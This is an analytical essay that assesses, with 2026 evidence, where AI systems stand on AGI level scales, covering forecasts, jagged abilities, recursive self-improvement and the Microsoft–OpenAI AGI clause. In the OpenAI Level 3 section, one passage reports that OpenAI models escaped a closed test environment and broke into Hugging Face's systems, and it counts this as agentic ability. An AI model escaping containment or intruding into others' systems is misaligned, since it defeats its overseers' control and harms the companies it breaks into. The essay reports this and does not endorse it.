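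Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a file of notes, as long as it learns and adapts in the way people expect. This fits the DeepMind grid, where a system's level depends on what it can do, not on how it does it. It is still an open question whether notes are enough for a job that takes months to learn.

Marcus raises a different, economic objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, and considers this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The finding predates Astra, and firms can fail to profit from a capable system because they use it badly or haven't reorganized their work. Morris and colleagues also exclude deployment from their levels. Low returns are therefore only indirect evidence, though one would expect them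 from systems that can do a great deal but not reliably.

Whether the best systems of 2026 have reached Level 2 depends on what "most" cognitive tasks means. If a simple majority is enough, they probably have, because so much cognitive work consists of reading, writing, calculating and programming. If the share has to be "a very high percentage", as Morris and colleagues expect, they are still at Level 1 because of their results in research and long-term learning. Both conclusions remain judgments until someone tests a system against skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks.

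Forrester placed Astra at the first of four stages on its own scale, a stage it calls "competent AGI". The label is easy to misread because it is almost the same as the name of DeepMind's Level 2, but Forrester's condition is much weaker. A stage-one system only has to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is an odd condition for general intelligence, particularly since Forrester's own definition of AGI requires acting across domains. Forrester also found Astra barely over the threshold for learning and described collaboration as "the thin leg".

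### OpenAI's Levels 3, 4 and 5

**Level 3, Agents.** Astra can take actions, so it meets OpenAI's loose definition. Its ability to operate ordinary software is one of its main selling points, and ARC Prize independently confirmed that it can act toward a goal in unfamiliar surroundings. In July 2026, the public learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is also evidence of Level 3 ability, because the definition doesn't require that anyone wanted the actions.

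A stricter version of Level 3 would require an agent that can work unsupervised, and the evidence that current systems meet that standard is much weaker. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. If a job consisted of ten such tasks and success at each were independent, Astra would complete all ten only about 4% of the time (0.726 to the tenth power). This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but a system that fails this often still needs someone to check its work.

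**Level 4, Innovators.** Two more examples fit the weaker reading, "aid in invention". According to Axios, Astra helped to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. Brockman told Stratechery that one of OpenAI's models had sped up the design of the company's own chip, Jalapeño. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers collected as many of the model's improvements as they could instead of studying each one. Reading through them afterwards, they found that a number were ideas already on their list that they would never have got around to.

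In this example, a model helped with an invention without contributing a new idea. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI's internal model, though not Astra, meets the stricter reading, which requires AI to invent things itself.

**Level 5, Organizations.** No independently checked result shows an AI doing the work of a whole organization. Huang's standard from March, an app that earns a fortune and then disappears, is closer to a lucky product than to a company. He put the chance of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at 0%. That is only an opinion about the agents of early 2026, but it carries some weight because he was keen to announce AGI. Forrester's description of Astra also counts against Level 5. Forrester found that current models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared understanding that colleagues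 have, and even a simple organization would be hard to run without these abilities.

### Placements by scale

The table includes scales from earlier sections. Where a scale has no published result for a 2026 system, the older one is dated.

| Scale | Best-supported placement | Strongest contrary evidence | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind grid | Level 1; probably Level 2 if "most" means more than half | OpenAI's agents fail over half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours | A 2026 system against skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks |
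| OpenAI's five levels | Level 3, and the weaker reading of Level 4 | Astra fails more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Reliability over several days; running an organization |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | AL3 for most of the work and AL4 for 26% (August 2026) | Claude models made the ratings, and the line between AL3 and AL4 is blurred | The same work rated by outsiders |
| AGI Score | 57% for GPT-5 (2025) | Zero for long-term memory storage | Astra and its competitors; a sample of real adults |
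| DeepMind's ten faculties | None for a real system | Large gaps in the available tests | A full profile of any system |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours at 50% success for Claude Mythos Preview | Much shorter horizons at 80% success and on everyday research | Reliable values above 16 hours; the horizon that would count as AGI |
| ECI | A gain of about 14 points a year, with no AGI mark | One number hides uneven abilities | People on the same scale |
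| ARC-AGI-3 | Better than the human median, with the Provider Adapter | 62.7% with the Standard harness | Open-ended problems; learning that lasts |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two of ten, by Marcus's estimate | Eight are needed, including two of the four hardest | A ruling by the judges |
| Forrester's four stages | Stage 1 | Stage 1 requires only one domain and close supervision | A test by anyone other than Forrester |

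## Whether current systems are far from the top levels

The case that AI is still far from the top levels has three premises:

- Current systems are at a low level.
- The levels above them represent a large gap in capability.
- Closing that gap will take either many years of slow progress or something that nobody has invented yet.

If all three are true, AGI is a long way off in time, and ASI is further still. But a low level and a large gap are facts about capability, and a large gap in capability can take less time to close than a small one, just as a town 50 kilometers away on an empty road can take less time to reach than one 10 kilometers away in heavy traffic.

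Current systems' low level on the DeepMind grid is weaker evidence than it seems that they are far from AGI. The best systems of 2026 are at Level 1 out of 5, or at Level 2 if "most" tasks means more than half. Level 2 is already AGI by most definitions, so these systems are at most one level from AGI. They are three or four levels from ASI.

### What "70 to 80% there" means

The levels only rank systems, so even four levels could be a short distance. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview published on April 1, 2026, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had arrived. Brockman answered with a percentage, saying he was "basically like 70-80% there", but admitted that drawing the line was more a matter of feeling than of science. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and described it as a system that could do almost any intellectual task people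 do on a computer, though much better at some than at others.

His figure could be the share of the distance AI has covered, the share of tasks it can do, or how convinced he was. The first reading fits the timeline poorly. In September he said "I do think we're there," as the AGI Society notes, which would mean AI covered the last 20 to 30 points in five months. At that pace the whole distance would have taken about two years, but OpenAI had been working on it for more than ten. Either progress was much faster at the end or he changed his mind about where the end was.

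A share of tasks is a more natural reading, because in the same interview Brockman said that the models of December 2025 went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. That is a big change for users, but it doesn't mean that only a fifth of the work remains.

The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows why. With a slope of 1, a system has to gain 2.8 units of ability to go from 20% of a set of tasks to 80%, and another 3.2 units to go from 80% to 99%. A system that has just made Brockman's jump would therefore still have more than half of the gain in ability from 20% to 99% ahead of it. Real tasks may not follow this curve, but there is also no reason to expect each percentage point to be equally hard.

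### The last 20%

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

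Suppose there are ten domains of mental ability, and every job needs five of them, with all combinations equally common. A system that is better than people in eight domains and useless in the other two could do only 22% of the jobs, because the rest need at least one of those two.

| Domains in which the system outperforms people | Share of jobs it could do alone |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 22% |
| 9 of 10 | 50% |
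| 10 of 10 | 100% |

In this example, the tenth domain adds as many jobs as the first nine combined. Real jobs are messier, and people can take over the parts that a system does badly. Still, a system could be 80% of the way to AGI on a list of domains while an employer could give it much less than 80% of the work.

The last 20% may also be the hardest part, depending on why it is last. Brockman told Kantrowitz that AI companies have become very good at training models on tasks whose results they can measure. They started with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and have found poems much harder to grade. If he is right, the remaining tasks are disproportionately those on which the usual training works least well, so past progress is a poor guide to how quickly models will learn them.

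A more hopeful possibility is that many of the remaining failures have the same cause. A system that can't remember last week will fail at long projects, at getting to know a customer and at learning a new job, and a single advance in memory might fix all three. The last 20% could therefore be twenty separate problems or just one or two, and the percentage would be the same either way. Brockman also thinks that AI can increasingly grade open-ended work if people give it a list of criteria.

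### The parts that may be missing

Many researchers believe that current methods won't be enough to reach AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 52% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are sufficient, and 26% thought they might be. The survey was small and conducted online, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the belief that a breakthrough is needed is evidently common.

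One candidate for the missing part is continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory because it lacks this ability. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on an essay by Tim Genewein, he adds that current models are also weak at understanding how the world works, making decisions, and forming truly new concepts. He reports no agreement on whether improved versions of today's designs can overcome these weaknesses. He still takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, so it is possible to accept that parts are missing without thinking that AGI is far off.

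Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, goes further, arguing that models that produce text one piece at a time can't reach human level, partly because they lack a world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets its owner predict what an action will do before trying it. For example, a child who has knocked one cup off a table knows roughly what will happen to the next one. Sarma and colleagues describe LeCun's proposed alternative as a system that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting text.

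Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the broadest version of LeCun's claim, because a player has to work out how each game behaves to win it. A system built around a language model can therefore acquire something that works as a world model, at least in a small game with fixed rules. LeCun could still be right about far less orderly settings, such as a kitchen or a hospital ward.

Gary Marcus is more concerned with how models fail on inputs unlike their training data. In an October 2025 talk summarized by R&D World, he said that these failures keep recurring and that he had written about them as early as 1998. His examples included models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and others that drew five hands when asked for three. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likewise observed that the same models can solve complex math problems but struggle with some very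 dumb ones.

A list of silly mistakes shows that a system is unreliable, but not how far it is from AGI. People make silly mistakes too. It would be more informative to know how many of these mistakes disappear with each new model and which ones never do. Marcus's examples also predate the models of 2026, though his general complaint doesn't depend on those examples.

A gap in reliability may be larger than it looks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A system that gets 99% of steps right will finish the job only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will finish it 90% of the time. The systems differ by less than one percentage point per step, but only the second is much use to anyone who can't check its work.

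Marcus also doubts that developers can keep improving models by making them bigger. He says the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are only observations, like Moore's Law about computer chips, which he says stopped holding. As evidence, he cited two disappointing models from 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and GPT-5. Developers may also run out of text to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

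He is right that nothing guarantees these trends will continue. But two disappointing models are weak evidence that the trends have ended, and the following year's results were evidence against his view. Genewein and colleagues also think that developers may overcome the shortage of text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by acting in simulations or the real world. This has already worked for tasks with checkable answers, but it is still unclear whether it works for other tasks.

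Even if Marcus and LeCun are right that AGI needs a new idea, it could still arrive soon. In the Cybernews survey, about 22% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five years, for a total of 68 of the 103 researchers. Since 54 researchers thought that a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 must belong to both groups. Unless they meant that the breakthrough had already happened, they expect someone to make it soon.

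They could easily be wrong, because nobody can predict when a discovery will be made. If human-level AI needs one, it could arrive sooner or later than expected. LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer.

### How quickly difficult tests become easy

People who expect AGI soon often point to how quickly AI has mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years. One is MMLU, a 2020 test with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report scores of about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, compared with about 90% for human experts. Later models clustered in the high 80s, so the test was no longer useful for comparing them.

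Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet and his colleagues released in March 2025. The better of two GPT-5 versions scored about 18%. By February 20, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. FrontierMath Tier 4 also has little room for improvement, now that Astra has scored 97.6%.

These results refute the idea that AI progress is slow across the board. They are less useful for predicting broad ability, for several reasons.

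How fast a benchmark score rises depends partly on the test's design. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer nearly all of them. If models improve by 0.55 units of ability a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, their scores take two years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, but eight months on one with a slope of 12. The scoring method can also make progress look sudden. Some apparent leaps in ability turned into smooth curves when researchers gave credit for partly right answers.

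Developers also try to do well on popular tests, and sometimes the questions leak into the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions before. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a result. None of this shows that Astra's 97.6% is undeserved, but it is a good reason to prefer tests that no AI company has paid for or seen.

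The biggest difficulty in using tests to judge how close systems are to the top levels is that tests have to be easy to score, and tasks that are easy to score are also the easiest to train on. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, even though most people would think research mathematics is harder. So when systems quickly reach top scores on one test, that is strong evidence that they will soon do the same on the next easily scored test. It is much weaker evidence that they can negotiate a contract or learn a job over six months.

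ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence of general progress than MMLU because its puzzles are meant to be new to the system. Sarma and colleagues still think it is unclear how much of the gain in scores comes from better reasoning and how much from better adaptation to that kind of puzzle.

The argument that current systems are far from the top levels is only partly right for AGI. Current systems have real gaps, particularly in lasting memory and reliability, and nobody has shown that present methods will close them. But "far" is too strong for a gap of at most one level, given that several obstacles that were expected to last disappeared within a year or two.

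### From AGI to ASI

The gap in capability is much larger for ASI, which has to outperform the best specialists, or on some definitions whole fields of specialists, at virtually everything. Systems that fail at ordinary research tasks are not close to that. People disagree about how long it will take to close the gap. *Что будет после AGI* lists the four routes that Genewein considers: larger models, new methods, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI.

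Recursive improvement is the main reason some people expect a very large gap to close very quickly. If an AI system can speed up AI research, the result is a better system, which can speed up the research further. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement comes sooner than the one before it.

The next table compares three hypothetical loops. In each, AI research output doubles in the first 12 months. Each later doubling takes 80% as long as the previous one in one loop, just as long in another, and 125% as long in the third.

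| Time for each later doubling | Output after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the previous one | 2 times | 4.9 times | 148 times | No limit |
| The same | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 32 times |
| 125% of the previous one | 2 times | 3.5 times | 8.6 times | 12 times |

In the top row, the doubling times add up to exactly 60 months, so the formula reaches infinity after five years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is the original "singularity". No real quantity can grow to infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect that friction would bend such a curve into an S shape long before then. They consider it unknown where the curve would bend.

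The three loops are identical after a year. After two years they are hard to tell apart, because the difference between 3.5 and 4.9 times is well within the error of any current measure of research output. The evidence from 2026 covers about this much of the curve. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is consistent with all three loops.

Other evidence of self-improvement is also ambiguous. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to have been "instrumental in creating itself", and 26% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that recursive self-improvement already exists. But using AI to build AI is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the easy discoveries come first, research may need more and more automation just to keep up its present pace. AI could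 then do a rapidly growing share of the work without research speeding up.

People's impressions are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason for caution about self-reports. Most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies' own staff and records.

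A loop also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. AlphaZero could teach itself to play far better than any human because the rules of a game determine who won. According to Mediafax, Genewein warns that self-improvement can get stuck where evaluation is unreliable. This may already be happening, since METR's staff looked at AI tests designed by models and found none of them useful. A loop that works in programming and mathematics could stall in areas where someone has to judge the result, and ASI has to be superhuman in those areas too.

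There are physical and financial limits as well. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year: computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The growth in spending is the hardest to sustain. The largest technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, and three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $4.7 trillion a year. Even if spending stopped growing, the other two trends would keep making computing for AI cheaper.

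Experiments take time too. If 30% of the time in AI research goes to waiting for training runs that greater intelligence can't shorten, even infinitely fast AI researchers would make research at most 3.3 times faster. That would be too little for an intelligence explosion, but enough to fit ten years of progress into three. A clever system might find ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments, though.

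Estimates of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence therefore vary widely. Nick Bostrom calls a transition fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Sarma and colleagues describe some researchers who expect at least a decade between AI that can do all AI research and superintelligence, because of limits in hardware, data and ideas. The evidence from 2026 makes the fastest scenarios look unlikely in the near term, since people still direct most of the work, but it doesn't show whether the transition would take a few years or a few decades.

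### Forecasts in years

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters often predict different events. The table gives the median or central estimates of several forecasts, each with its own target.

| Source | What has to happen | Estimate | Previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 2060 (2022) |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 2164 (2022) |
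| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | A system meets the site's own criteria for AGI | About 2033 | About 2070 (2020) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |

Sarma and colleagues report all of these except Kokotajlo's. They note that Metaculus needs checkable criteria, which tends to make its version of AGI easier to reach than most. Kokotajlo's milestone concerns only programming, so the five-year gap between his date and Metaculus's is not necessarily a disagreement.

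The two dates from the researchers' survey seem inconsistent. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later than the first. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to deployment, because replacing workers takes longer than building a machine that could replace them. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity. But the wording of a question also has a large effect on the answers, and a 69-year gap is a reason to be cautious about quoting either date alone.

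The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked about more specific events. In results from November 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven, so if OpenAI's proof survives checking and meets the terms of the prize, something the second group thought unlikely by 2040 will have happened within a year of those results. That would still be the outcome of only one question, in the field where AI is strongest.

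In the most recent survey, Cybernews counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. In that survey, 68 researchers thought that such a system exists or will exist within five years, while about 4% of respondents thought it was impossible. Respondents were more cautious about ASI. About 6% thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it could take more than 25 years, Playtech.ro reports.

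Company leaders tend to give earlier dates. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, a forecast that can be checked by early 2028. Leaders like him see models before they are released, but they also use such predictions to raise money.

The record of earlier forecasts is poor. In an analysis of 95 predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that expert predictions looked no different from amateur ones, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, because it either hasn't arrived or arrived so recently that people still argue about it. Being good at predicting next year's test scores may not help much in predicting when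 AGI will arrive.

In the 2020s, though, the forecast dates for AGI began to move closer. Metaculus forecasters put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. The surveyed researchers moved their estimate 13 years earlier in a single year. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the earlier estimates were too late. But the revisions may all reflect a single surprise, the success of language models, so they don't prove that today's estimates are also too late.

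Individual forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, but after seeing the models of early 2026 he moved his programming milestone earlier again. Karpathy said around late 2025 that AGI was a decade away. Many people took this as a skeptical view, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it would have been an unusually early date in the surveys of the 2010s.

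## Objections to describing AI progress in levels

Placements and forecasts both assume that levels are a sensible way to describe AI systems. A better scale could fix some of the faults critics have found, but a few of their objections would apply to any general scale.

### Uneven abilities

In a 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants who used AI for realistic tasks. The AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026). The experimenters called this a "jagged technological frontier".

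The result is a problem for summing up a system in one level. A manager who hears that an assistant matches the median consultant would reasonably use it for most consulting work, without knowing on which tasks it does harm. Better models haven't solved this problem. Helen Toner observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep failing, often at confusing things, even as they improve.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to measure this unevenness in January 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each task and give the result as a z-score. Its unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

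z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

If human scores follow a bell curve, a z-score of 1 is better than about 84% of people and a z-score of −1 is better than about 16%. Morris and colleagues cap the z-scores, for example at −3 and 3, so that one extreme result can't outweigh the others. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all tasks. A model gets 0 if it is equally good or equally bad at everything.

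One of the two tests in the example is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. People averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 6.96 above that average, so its z-score is 6.96 / 3.5, or 1.99.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
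| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. It fell because the newer model improved more at visual puzzles than at mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration, but the numbers show a weakness in the method. A perfect result would be a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47. The comparison groups also differ, because AIME attracts strong mathematics students. Gemini would look far more uneven if the testers compared it with ordinary adults on both tests.

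One proposed answer to the objection that a single level hides uneven abilities is to publish a profile of the system's abilities alongside its level. The level would describe the system's minimum general ability, and the profile would show where it exceeds that minimum. This works well for comparing systems. One model might be very persuasive but often wrong about facts, while another is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules. Both could be at the same level, and a regulator would need the profiles to see that they call for different precautions.

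Treating the level as a floor also makes the DeepMind grid stricter. The original rule requires a minimum performance on most tasks, but if a floor across all skills is taken literally, the weakest skill sets the level. Knowing the weakest skill is useful for an assistant that has to work unsupervised, but less so in mathematics, where a single correct proof solves the problem, as Coey points out in *On Jaggedness*. Morris and colleagues themselves think that a system with strong enough skills in some areas could transform society long before its weakest skill reaches the AGI level.

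A profile also doesn't help much with a particular task, because a model can fail on one request and succeed on a very similar one. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with planks that sag more when the pylons are further apart. If spans of 2 meters and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones, just as a model can get better overall and remain as uneven as before.

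Gans assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. This is doubtful, since many people ask about common subjects, on which models have the most training data. But he is right that if people knew which tasks were close to what a model knows well, they could safely use it for those tasks. A score for "reasoning" or "writing" is too broad to show them which tasks these are.

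Some evidence suggests that the unevenness extends to individual questions. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of language models on 155 open-ended scientific questions, asking for as many different ideas as possible. The stronger models varied more from question to question, listing very many ideas for some and few for others. Part of this is expected, because a model that averages only two ideas per question can't fall far below that average. The models were also fairly old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another language model judged the answers.

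The unevenness may not last. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes it to training data, which capture people's behavior but omit many of the mental processes behind it, and proposes training models on data about those processes. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to persist but accept that a very advanced system might be able to remove its own weaknesses. A single level would describe a system without such weaknesses much better than it describes today's models.

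### Human ability as a ruler

Another objection is that human ability is a poor standard for systems whose strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. Morris and colleagues accept part of this, calling jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are also better at some things than others, but their abilities are the baseline, so a model counts as jagged only where its abilities differ from theirs. If language models were the baseline, a typical person would look very jagged, because people can tie their shoelaces but can't read a novel in a minute.

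Some AI abilities have no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which senses distance with laser pulses, and generating images directly. Language models can also take in text without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand such text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page, which is a sensible comparison, but lidar has no similar one. If nobody can do a task, every person scores zero, so the human standard deviation is zero and the z-score, which divides by it, is undefined.

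The DeepMind grid's creators warned that even a shared test may not measure the same thing in people and machines. Repeating a long list of digits backwards strains a person's working memory. A language model can look back at the list, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can keep track of a complicated argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as an open question whether each human test that researchers adapt for machines still measures the same thing.

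The best reply to this objection is that people designed jobs, exams and laws for other people, so it is useful to know whether a system can do what people do, even if it does it differently. Engines can be rated in horsepower, although they work differently from horses, because both produce power. But nobody has shown that general ability is a single quantity shared by people and machines, so comparisons with people are more reliable for individual tasks than for an overall level.

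### The driving analogy

AI researchers borrowed their numbering from the levels of driving automation, which divide duties between driver and car and don't grade skill. This can mislead people. Someone who knows that a Level 4 car doesn't need a driver on standby might assume that a Level 4 AI doesn't need a supervisor. On the DeepMind grid, Level 4 means only that a system outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most tasks, and it could still do very badly at the rest.

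The analogy with driving automation also wrongly suggests that developers can declare the level of their own AI systems. A manufacturer can declare a car's level because it reflects the design, but an AI system's level depends on how well it performs, and its developer can be wrong about that.

DeepMind's researchers never claimed that the two kinds of level measure the same thing, and they graded autonomy separately. The objection is a good reason not to explain the grid by comparing it to the levels used for self-driving cars, but it doesn't show that the grid is wrong.

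The AI levels also left out what may be the most useful part of the driving standard, the conditions under which a system can work without help. A company could state such conditions for accounting software, for example that it handles domestic invoices under $5,000 by itself and passes all others to a person. Customers could check this claim and would know where they still need staff. They would find it more useful than a general level, though they would learn very little from it about progress toward AGI.

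### Rules for judging and revising claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, objects that definitions of AGI lack agreed rules for deciding who has met them. Using design science, a kind of research that builds tools for practical problems, the paper develops a checklist for judging whether a definition could settle a public dispute. Five criteria are scored low, partial or high. The sixth, who controls the definition, is assessed in writing because a definition can be good even if its author benefits from it.

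| Criterion | Question | DeepMind grid | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Can independent testers apply it and agree on the result? | Partial | It describes the tests it needs but doesn't supply them |
| Generality | Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results? | High | Generality is one of its dimensions |
| Explicitness on autonomy | Does it specify whether the system must act on its own? | High | It grades autonomy separately |
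| Reference standard | Does it specify precisely what the system has to match? | Partial | It uses human percentiles, but they need more detail |
| Procedural stability | Does the same rule keep its meaning over time? | Partial | It has no set procedure for changing the levels or tests |
| Governance | Who wrote it, who benefits, who certifies results and who can revise it? | Not scored | DeepMind wrote it and has an interest in the placements; it provides no outside check or appeal |

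The score for generality is too high. The grid has no fixed list of tasks, so a company could choose the list after seeing its system's results, which this criterion is meant to prevent. In the earlier ten-task example, splitting one task into three moved a system from Level 3 to Level 2.

Aguilera Briones also rates the AGI Score too highly, giving it high marks for operationalizability and the reference standard even though its results depend on the grader and its creators didn't test a sample of well-educated adults. Aguilera Briones scored all the definitions alone and acknowledges that other people might score them differently.

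The paper then tests the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only a definition based on performance at selected tasks could support the claim. The AGI Score and the ARC approach did not support it. It was unclear whether current systems met OpenAI's charter definition, because nobody had shown that AI could replace workers across the economy.

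Some of this evidence is now old. The best competition entry in 2025 solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and models have become much better at such tests since then. But the complaint about missing rules still applies, for example to Brockman's and Huang's announcements, which specified no test or standard of evidence, as the AGI Society notes.

DeepMind could reply that it was offering a vocabulary, not a set of rules for settling disputes. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition can have other purposes, such as helping people coordinate, and that vagueness does less harm in those cases. This is a good defense of the grid, but not of a company that announces it has reached a level. Such a company would need to publish a dated list of tests and state what share of tasks counts as "most". Any later change to the rules should apply only to later results.

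### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Companies that define AGI can also have a financial interest in what counts as AGI. The clearest example is the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019. OpenAI announced that year that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI.

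OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Profits also depend on competition, so a mediocre system with no competitors might pass, and a highly capable one might fail if rival companies sold something similar at cost.

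Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature announcement. The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Several things depended on AGI under the new terms:

- Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI.
- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, as OpenAI explained when it announced the terms.
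- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they reached AGI. The panel was an improvement because the company claiming to have reached AGI no longer had the final say.

The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026, before OpenAI had formally declared AGI. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI (2026) stated that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes Brockman as saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

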